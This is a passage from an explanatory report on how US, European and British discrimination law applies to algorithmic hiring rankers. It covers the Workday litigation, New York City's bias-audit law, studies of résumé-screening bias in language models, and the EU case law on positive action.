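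They are probably right, because a vendor can usually offer a plausible story about why a feature matters. Even under the opinion, a model that weighted hair length, like the one in the earlier simulation, would be hard to defend. But a rejected applicant would first have to discover what the model was doing. The opinion would require her complaint to include facts showing that a specific practice caused the disparity, and she would normally write it before she had access to the model.

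### What has changed in federal enforcement

The federal government had largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases before the opinion appeared. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give such cases low priority. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

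The EEOC then planned to close all its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025, according to an internal memorandum obtained by Bloomberg Law. *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the agency would probably send the people who filed those charges letters allowing them to sue in federal court. The agency's enforcement plan of June 4, 2026 formally prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review.

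De Kervor and Levine (2026) describe a second Justice Department opinion, dated June 12, in which the department concluded that federal law on credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC is also withdrawing guidance and has proposed collecting less data. On October 29, 2026, it revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in employment decisions (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). In July it had proposed ending the annual reports in which private employers with 100 or more employees give the number of workers in each job category by race and sex. It took comments until August 24. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) cites an estimate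 that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. The reports are of limited use to someone challenging a ranking because they don't include data on who applied.

### The fate of the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC and the Justice Department are close to rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. Each submitted a rescission for White House review on October 16, 2026, according to the regulatory review list *Executive Order Review Search Results*, and both were still under review in late October. The list shows no matching submission from the Labor Department, which also adopted the Guidelines in 1978. Each agency's version remains in place until a final rule takes effect, which the EEOC's agenda projected for January 2027.

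The EEOC also plans to end the duty to keep records, but it must first propose a rule and invite comments. DirectEmployers reports that on June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House renewed approval of the EEOC's data collection under the Guidelines until June 2029. Employers therefore still have to keep records that allow an analysis of their selection procedures by race and sex.

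SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, argued against rescission. It cited research suggesting that validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20 to 50 per cent, and warned that managers without a common framework would define merit as they pleased. Its members carry out validation studies, so they have an interest in keeping the rules. But the productivity argument does not depend on discrimination law, since an employer has to validate a test to know whether it works.

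Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the agencies' instructions for proving that a test is job related, but the employer would still have to prove it. The National Law Review calls it an open question whether courts would still find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive. They might, because the Guidelines never bound judges, who used them mainly as a summary of good practice.

### What remains in force

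Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the June opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says that it binds every federal agency. OPM, the federal personnel office, has followed it. On either view, the opinion does not bind the courts, and Title VII has not changed.

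A rejected applicant can therefore still sue, although without the EEOC she has to pay for the case and gather the evidence herself. States can also enforce their own laws, and DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* lists four states that have recently added disparate impact or the Uniform Guidelines to theirs.

The Justice Department promised too much when, in announcing the opinion, it told businesses that they could use tests generally related to job performance "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because groups obtain different results. Title VII protects an employer that relies in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but this opinion came from another agency. Unless the EEOC formally adopts it, an employer that stops validating its tests probably cannot use the opinion as a defence. The lawyers and labour economists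 in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* also say that the opinion does not free employers from monitoring the results of their selection tools.

### What a designer of rankings would have to show

If women challenged the city's screening model, which passed them at less than half the rate of men, the established reading of Title VII would require the city to prove that the model's scores measure or predict job performance. Under the June opinion, the city could probably win by explaining why the information the model uses is relevant to the work. The two readings differ similarly on the other choices in designing a ranking.

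| Design choice | Established reading | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Using a test or model as an input | Evidence that it measures or predicts performance in the job | A plausible link to the job, which the opinion presumes for common tests |
| Ranking by score instead of using a pass mark | Evidence that higher scorers are likely to do better | A sensible reason to prefer higher scores |
| Choosing weights or a merging rule | Evidence for the combined ranking, if the court treats it as one practice | A sensible reason, and only if the plaintiff first proves that this choice caused the disparity |
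| Refusing an alternative with less impact | A showing that the alternative would serve the employer's purpose less well | A reasonable doubt about the alternative's cost or effectiveness |
| Assigning places by race | Unlawful without a valid affirmative action plan | Unlawful, except perhaps to remedy specific past discrimination |

The validation study in the earlier example of 1,000 workers found a correlation of only 0.06. That would be more than enough under the June opinion, but a court applying the established reading could find it too weak to justify a large disparity.

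The rules on alternatives would also change how courts treat uncertainty. Lowering the weight on a cognitive test from 75 to 50 per cent, which did not reduce expected performance in the earlier example, qualifies as an alternative even under the June opinion. But the employer would have estimated the effect on performance from a sample, and a sample of only 200 employees would give a rough estimate. Under the opinion, the employer could call the alternative's effectiveness debatable and win. Under the established reading, the same uncertainty could help the plaintiff, because the employer could not show that the higher weight selects better workers.

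The result for a merged list may depend on whether anyone can separate the inputs. If the disparity comes from the combination, as in the four-candidate example, a plaintiff could use the statute's exception and challenge the process as a whole. But the June opinion would still require her to isolate a specific practice. She could best answer by naming the merging rule as that practice and showing that another rule applied to the same input rankings produces a smaller disparity.

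A designer cannot know which reading a court will apply in a few years. Evidence that the ranking predicts performance would satisfy either one. Choosing weights for their effect on a racial group's share of the places is riskier, because a court that follows the opinion would treat that as intentional discrimination, even though a court that accepts the established reading may consider it lawful. A designer who changes the weights should therefore record at the time why the new ones predict performance at least as well as the old.

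## Who must test a hiring ranker, and who is liable for its results?

Many employers subscribe to a program that ranks their applicants, and the vendor may supply the same program to thousands of other companies. If the program disadvantages a protected group, a rejected applicant can sue the employer that used it, and a lawsuit in California is testing whether she can also sue the vendor. Few American laws expressly require anyone to test such a program. A New York City law does, but its formula provides little information about the top of a ranking.

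### The claims against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the personnel software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched his work there as a contractor. His résumé showed that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so a program could have inferred his race and approximate age.

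Mobley sued Workday rather than any of the employers. The federal statutes he relied on bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then added the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him on both theories, according to Epstein Becker Green.

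### When is a vendor the employer's agent?

Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII and the statutes on age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company is an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the company uses software or people to perform the function.

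Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they have no intent to discriminate. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because an employment agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She let his disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

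Not every software company is an agent. Lin's example was an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birth date and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A vendor of software that merges rankings could be an agent or not, depending on how the software works. If the employer supplies the input rankings and chooses the weights, the program resembles a spreadsheet. If the program learns its own weights from past hiring decisions, or the vendor sets them, the vendor has a much weaker argument that the program only carries out the employer's instructions.

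An employer remains liable even when a vendor acts as its agent. Lin cited the Supreme Court's view that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to someone else. An applicant may still prefer to sue the vendor, because one case can then cover many employers.

### From one applicant to a nationwide case

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which people who want to take part must opt in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Three things must be true of a member's application:

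- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened it.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

A person can therefore belong to the group without proving that the software rejected her. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Lin wrote that someone rated "low" could qualify for the group, but she left the parties to work out whether "good" counts as a recommendation.

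Workday objected that employers configure the tools differently and that applicants vary in their qualifications. Lin replied that the plaintiffs were challenging one recommendation system and could use shared evidence to show whether it disadvantaged older people overall. Qualifications might affect who can recover damages, but they are not an element of the initial disparate-impact claim. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected.

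The standard for preliminary certification is low. Certification only leads to potential members receiving notice, and the defendant can ask the court to break up the collective once it has the evidence, as Workday has now done.

### Where the case stands

Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts have held that applicants cannot. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks Workday's arguments on this point were weak, but because the courts disagree, a later appeal is a real threat to the age claim. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately.

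In March, Lin dismissed the California-law claims of several plaintiffs who live outside the state and applied for jobs elsewhere, but she let them try again. They then alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated its tools at its California headquarters, and on June 22 she held that this was enough. She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

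The June ruling also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a claim that the software infers disability from signs such as gaps in employment. Workday had argued only that the plaintiff wasn't permitted to add this allegation, and the court did not consider whether it was plausible. The defeat for Workday that Sellers (2026) describes in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* was therefore narrow. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

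On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the proposed classes as covering race, sex, age and disability. Unlike the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, a class can include people who have not opted in. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to dissolve the collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact.

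The federal government is unlikely to sue over a hiring ranker's disparate impact. The EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), and it has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims.

### How to prove impact across many employers

Mobley's record of rejections was enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak proof of bias. As the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had this chance of success, independently of the others, about one in 2,600 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time.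 If the chance were only 2 per cent, because the jobs were competitive or a poor match, about one in eight would be.

The plaintiffs need to compare older and younger applicants for the same job. Combining all the applications could mislead, because older people may apply more often for jobs with few openings, as women did in the earlier example of drivers and clerks. A standard solution is to calculate, for each posting, how many older applicants the tool would recommend if age made no difference, then add up the differences between the actual and expected numbers.

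Suppose a tool scores 50 applicants for a job, 20 of them over 40, and recommends 10. If age made no difference, it would recommend four older applicants on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A posting where it recommends only three shows nothing. But if the average over 100 such postings is 3.5, the total is 350 instead of 400. The standard deviation of the total is 14, so the shortfall is about 3.6 standard deviations, which chance is very unlikely to explain. (The ratio of recommendation rates would be 0.81, so this tool would meet the four-fifths rule.)

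To do this, the plaintiffs have to know who was over 40, and Workday says the data they obtained do not include age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could serve as a substitute. Ages estimated this way contain errors, and random errors make a real gap look smaller. But according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, it is the most serious weakness in the age claim, because shared statistical evidence was the reason for hearing these people's claims together.

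The plaintiffs also have to show which applications the tools scored. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each decides whether to turn the AI features on. The challenged features are Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which both measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data. In 2025 Workday tried to keep applicants scored by its HiredScore products out of the collective, but Lin ordered it to list the customers that had enabled AI features, as HR Dive reports. If the three features work differently, the plaintiffs may need separate statistics for each.

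Workday also disputes causation, noting that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Declarations from people who joined a lawsuit over rejections cannot measure rejection rates by age, and the argument would need those rates to be strong. A more informative test would check whether older applicants' chances fell relative to younger applicants' after employers switched a feature on.

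Finally, Workday says that recruiters decide whom to reject. That argument is more relevant to whether the tool affects who gets hired than to whether it affects applicants' scores. Under *Teal*, an applicant can challenge a barrier at an early stage whatever the final result, and Lin held that applicants seeking only to stop a practice need not show that they would have been hired. Human review also does not necessarily remove a bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates without a biased recommendation, but when the AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90 per cent of the time.

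### What New York City requires

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. This requirement applies even if no one has sued. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

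The auditor calculates an impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that passes or rejects people, it is the ratio in the four-fifths rule, so the city's screening model in the earlier examples would have an impact ratio of 0.43 for women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample:

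scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum for either ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.43 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although it has also given rejected applicants evidence for a disparate-impact claim. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested for the bias alleged in the Workday collective action.

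### How a ranker can pass while its top ten is unbalanced

Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women with these results:

| Place in the ranking | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8 | 2 |
| 11–200 | 96 | 94 |
| 201–400 | 96 | 104 |

The 200 people who score above the median are 104 men and 96 women, so the scoring rates are 52 and 48 per cent and the women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer hires the top ten, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's, but most readers of the published summary would take the 0.92 as a good result.

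The scoring rate does not depend on the order within each half. If the tool had put ten men at the top and two more women somewhere between 11th and 200th place, the impact ratio would still be 0.92. A difference in spread alone can produce this pattern. If men and women both average 70 points but the standard deviation is 13 for men and 10 for women, the impact ratio is 1, yet the top ten will contain about eight men.

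The median is a sensible cutoff for an employer that interviews half its applicants. For one that hires 10 out of 400, the auditor should also calculate the selection rate at the top ten across many postings, because a single list of ten is too short to judge. The law allows this but does not require it.

Pooling employers' data can also hide a disparity. The city lets an employer rely on an audit of several employers' data if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median at one company, and the numbers are reversed at another, the pooled impact ratio is 1. Sellers mentions Stanford University research that similarly found that a tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out some groups.

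Many merged rankings probably fall outside the law. Under the city's rules, a score is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. In the earlier example, the test counted for 50 per cent, the model for 30 and the panel for 20, so the model would not need an audit. The program that merges the inputs probably wouldn't either, because the rules cover machine learning only where a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights.

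### Do employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls within the definition, and one that concludes it does not has no duty to publish anything. The study takes its title from the resulting ambiguity, since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no covered tool, has interpreted the rules narrowly or is ignoring them.

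The city has done little to resolve it. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, though candidates can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about, and it had received only two complaints in two years.

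Fines can reach $1,500 per violation and accumulate daily, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer that uses a tool for months could owe a large amount, but only if the city discovers the violations.

### What the states require

The states have mostly extended their discrimination laws to automated tools without prescribing a formula.

| State | Main rule for automated hiring | Status |
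|---|---|---|
| California | Discrimination law covers automated systems and vendors that act as agents; employers must keep the data for four years | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and must give notice that they use AI | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Disparate-impact rules under the state's discrimination law apply to automated tools | In force since December 15, 2025 |
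| Connecticut | Employers may not use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | The 2024 AI Act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and yearly impact assessments | Postponed in 2025 from February 1 to June 30, 2026 |

California does not require employers to test their hiring rankers, but its regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did in response. An employer that ignored a bad result could therefore be worse off than one that acted on it.

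The Workday case shows a problem with this incentive. The company says publicly that it rigorously tests its products, but on June 1, 2026 it won a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, according to Law360. A vendor that tests under its lawyers' direction may thus be able to keep the results from applicants, though it normally can't use them in its own defence without giving up the privilege. Employers should ask for the right to see test results, or to run their own test, before they sign a contract for such a tool.

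Illinois goes further than California by singling out zip codes, which a model can easily use to infer race, and banning their use as a proxy. But its law does not mention business necessity, so it is unclear whether an employer could justify a tool with a discriminatory effect by showing that it predicts performance.

New Jersey's rules matter because they put the disparate-impact doctrine in state law while federal agencies are abandoning it. The state's civil rights agency had already advised in January 2025 that an employer can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if a vendor developed it. Connecticut's provision, which Mills calls the strictest on employer liability in any state, is also aimed at employers who blame the vendor.

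Colorado originally planned the broadest duties, covering both developers and the companies that use their systems. Legislators delayed the act to allow time for changes, so its 2024 text may not reflect what an employer there must do now.

### What audits of language models have found

Researchers have tested language models for bias by giving them the same résumé under different names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by similarity to a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and women's names in 11 per cent. Many articles still cite these figures as if they described hiring software in general.

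Studies of newer chat models give a different picture, especially for sex:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiafu An and colleagues, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) | Five models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities | Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men; differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired |
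| David Rozado, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) | 22 models chose between a man's and a woman's résumé for 70 occupations, with the names swapped | Models chose the woman 57 per cent of the time |
| Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) | Commercial and open models decided whom to interview, with details such as the company's culture and a selective hiring target | Interview rates up to 12 per cent apart, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men |

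The results conflict on race, possibly because the studies were designed differently. An and colleagues asked for a score, while Karvonen and Marks asked for a decision and added realistic details about the employer. Karvonen and Marks found that those details could produce a bias in models that had shown none with simpler instructions. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of the underlying model and has to test the tool with its own instructions. All the models in these studies also have successors, which is another reason to test again.

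Even a gap of 3 percentage points can fail the four-fifths rule if the tool passes only a small share of applicants.

Rozado also found that when two résumés appeared in one prompt, the models chose the first about 63 per cent of the time, a bias unrelated to protected groups. An employer that builds an input ranking from such comparisons should run each pair in both orders, or candidates' places will depend partly on the order in which their files were loaded.

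Karvonen and Marks offer a remedy that avoids the legal problem with group floors, which require the program to use a candidate's group. They found the directions in a model's internal activations that represent race and sex, and neutralised them while the model made its decisions, so that it was less able to use a candidate's group. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 per cent in every case, and usually below 1 per cent.

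A name-swapping audit cannot fully measure disparate impact. It changes only the name, while real applicants from different groups also differ in their colleges, career gaps and years of experience. A model could give names no weight and still reject older people because it gives long careers lower scores. To detect that, someone has to compare the results of real applicants, and usually only the employer and its vendor have those records.

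## What do European, British and Indian law require?

European and British law, like Title VII, forbid neutral practices that affect groups unequally without justification. They also let an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group, but only when the candidates are equally or almost equally qualified. Indian law requires public employers and universities to reserve places for certain groups.

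### Indirect discrimination

The European counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. The British test is almost the same, but requires the practice to be a "proportionate means" of achieving the aim.

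| Question | EU law | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| How large must the disparity be? | Large enough to be a "particular disadvantage", with no fixed figure | No fixed figure, but courts usually want a statistically significant gap |
| Must it have happened already? | No, a practice that would cause it is enough | Normally yes |
| What can justify it? | Any legitimate aim | A link to the job and business necessity |
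| Who has to deal with alternatives? | The employer, which must show that its practice is necessary | The plaintiff, who must prove that a better alternative exists |

The rule on alternatives matters most for rankings. If an employer could give a cognitive test less weight and still expect equally good workers, as in an earlier example, an American plaintiff would have to find and prove that alternative. A European plaintiff would have to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer would then have to show that it needs the higher weight, which it could hardly do.

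The lack of a fixed threshold can make results hard to predict. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that condition. The Court thought this gap too small to show indirect discrimination by itself, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords then held that the gap had persisted long enough, but that the government had justified the rule. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, which would have satisfied the four-fifths rule.

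A claimant does not have to explain the disparity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40 per cent of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage. This should help anyone who challenges a model that nobody can interpret. The employer can still defeat an individual's claim by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as arriving late.

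Applicants have less help getting evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin and refused to tell her whether it had hired someone else. The European Court of Justice held that she had no right to know, but that a court could count the refusal as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

### Why this test resists automation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that a programmer cannot turn European equality law into a fixed metric. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large a disparity must be and what justifies it. Wachter and her co-authors call this "contextual equality". A constraint that fixes the answers in advance takes these decisions away from judges.

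They propose a standard set of statistics instead, which they call conditional demographic disparity. Let R be a set of legitimate characteristics, such as the job someone applied for. Among the people who share those characteristics, let D be the protected group's share of those rejected and A its share of those selected. The group is at a disadvantage if

D > A.

The earlier example of drivers and clerks shows why the condition matters. Women were 59 per cent of all those rejected but only 30 per cent of those hired. The disparity disappears when each job is considered separately. Women were 20 per cent of both the hired and the rejected applicants for driving jobs, and 80 per cent of both for clerical jobs.

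Whether that settles the matter depends on why so many women applied to be clerks. If the city's recruiters had steered them there, comparing applicants only within each job would hide the discrimination. Choosing R is therefore a legal decision. The formula also has no tolerance for small gaps, because D exceeds A whenever the group's selection rate is lower than everyone else's, even by a fraction of a percentage point. It works for presenting evidence to a judge, as Wachter and her co-authors intended, but it would be a poor constraint for a ranking program, because if equal numbers of men and women apply for an odd number of posts, one sex is always at a disadvantage by this measure.

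*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) tested the idea by training classifiers with a fairness constraint in three scenarios. The constraint performed differently in each, and the paper concludes that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and the justification. This conclusion supports the original argument more than it challenges it.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth raise a more serious objection in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination, which an employer generally cannot justify. Most writers assume it is indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify. Direct discrimination includes using a criterion that exactly matches a protected group, whatever the motive. In 1990, for example, the House of Lords held that a council had directly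 discriminated by sex when it gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A ranker that marked down graduates of women-only colleges might also discriminate directly.

### When may an employer prefer the under-represented sex?

The European Court of Justice has set the limits of "positive action", the European term for affirmative action, mainly in four cases about women in public employment.

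Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann worked for the parks department of Bremen, Germany, and competed for a post as section manager. A conciliation board judged them equally qualified. Bremen's law then required the city to give Glissmann the post, because women held fewer than half the posts at that level. In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the Court held that EU law did not allow this automatic preference, even as a tie-break. It objected that the rule gave women "absolute and unconditional priority" and imposed equal representation instead of equal opportunity.

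Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule from another German state, which had told a male teacher that it would promote an equally qualified woman. This rule had an exception for cases where "reasons specific to an individual [male] candidate tilt the balance in his favour". The Court required that every man receive an objective assessment that could override the preference, and that the reasons for overriding it not themselves discriminate against women. It reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not have equal chances, because employers tend to promote the man, for example out of fear that a woman will interrupt her career.

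France and Britain had reasonably objected that the exception would rarely apply, so the usual result would be the same as in Bremen. But the exception matters a great deal for software because it requires someone to look at both candidates before the preference takes effect.

The Court went further in *Badeck* (2000). The German state of Hesse required its departments to plan to give women more than half of the vacancies in any sector where they were under-represented. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-158/97* (2000), this "flexible result quota" was lawful because the targets varied by department and the woman did not automatically win every tie. Stronger reasons, such as ending a man's long-term unemployment, could override the preference. The Court also approved:

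- targets for temporary academic posts based on women's share of graduates in each subject
- a reservation of half the training places for women, since men could train in the private sector
- a guarantee of interviews for qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented

The fourth case began with a committee vote on candidates for a chair at the University of Gothenburg. On scientific merit alone, Leif Anderson received five votes and a Ms Destouni three. When the committee also considered a Swedish rule favouring women, Destouni won by six votes to two. She withdrew, and the rector appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the committee had placed third, behind Anderson. Most committee members thought the difference between Anderson and Fogelqvist was considerable.

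The Swedish rule required the university to choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference was too great. In *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), the Court held that EU law did not allow this, even for a limited number of posts. It accepted a preference between candidates with "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", again provided that each person's situation was assessed objectively.

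### Which ranking constraints survive?

Under these decisions, a preference must favour the under-represented sex, apply only between candidates of about equal merit, and leave room for individual review. An automatic group floor on job offers fails these conditions whenever it selects someone clearly less qualified, and so does p-fairness. Damien, who loses a post to Aaliyah although the whole committee preferred him, would be in much the same position as Anderson. A looser constraint such as FA\*IR changes fewer places, but it changes them regardless of the difference in merit.

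With four posts, p-fairness gives one more place to a man, though the committee was evenly split between the candidates affected. The university might defend this if men were under-represented in the department, but someone would have to review the candidates individually rather than leave the choice to the program. An even split does not prove equal merit, since two members may think one candidate outstanding while the other two think him slightly weaker. Rankings do not show how strongly evaluators prefer one candidate to another, so the university would need scores or written assessments to show that the candidates were close in merit.

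A constraint on who gets an interview is easier to defend than one on who gets the job, because in *Badeck* the Court saw the interview guarantee as an extra opportunity rather than a guaranteed result. That guarantee covered only qualified women, so a program could remove applicants who did not meet the requirements and then apply a floor to the interview list.

European employers also have more freedom than American ones to choose criteria in order to help an under-represented group. In *Abrahamsson*, the European Court of Justice approved neutral criteria that generally favour women, such as ignoring career delays due to childcare, if they are transparent and open to review. An employer that gave less weight to unbroken service in order to help women would have a good defence in Europe. In the United States, the same motive could support a claim of intentional discrimination, though *Ricci*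 gives employers some protection when they design a procedure.

EU law now requires a tie-break in one setting, the selection of company directors. Under a 2022 directive, large listed companies that fall short of a target for the under-represented sex on their boards must prefer a candidate of that sex over an equally qualified candidate of the other sex, unless weightier legal reasons favour the other candidate. The usual target is 40 per cent of non-executive directors, and the deadline for reaching it was June 30, 2026.

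### Britain's tie-break

Section 159 of the *Equality Act 2010* lets an employer prefer a candidate because of any protected characteristic, not only sex, in recruitment or promotion. The employer must reasonably think that people with the characteristic are at a disadvantage or under-represented, and three further conditions apply:

1. The preferred candidate is "as qualified as" the other.
2. The employer does not have a policy of favouring people with the characteristic.
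3. The preference is a proportionate way of reducing the disadvantage or under-representation.

The official explanatory notes to the Equality Act say that "as qualified as" refers to the employer's own criteria for the job, not just to academic qualifications. In their example, a police force with few ethnic minority officers may prefer a minority candidate over equally qualified candidates if it also considers their comparative merits. An employer breaks the law if it hires a woman over a better-qualified man because it employs too few women.

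In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that Cheshire Police had misapplied this rule. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview as equally qualified and then given preference to those from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom it rejected, sued and won because passing the interview did not show that the candidates were equally qualified. It would therefore be risky in Britain, as it is in the United States, for an employer to use group membership to choose among candidates within a wide score band.

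The ban on a policy of preference restricts even narrow bands. A program that breaks every tie in favour of women applies such a policy, so an employer can use software to find the ties but needs a person to decide each one. The British requirement that candidates be equally qualified also seems stricter than the European Court's "substantially equivalent" merits. If a British employer chose a woman who had scored two points less than a man, as the American agency did in *Johnson*, it would have to show that the two were equally qualified under its criteria despite the scores.

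Section 159 covers only work, so a university that wants to favour some applicants for admission must rely on section 158. This general provision allows proportionate action to overcome a disadvantage, meet particular needs or increase low participation.

### What the AI Act asks, and when

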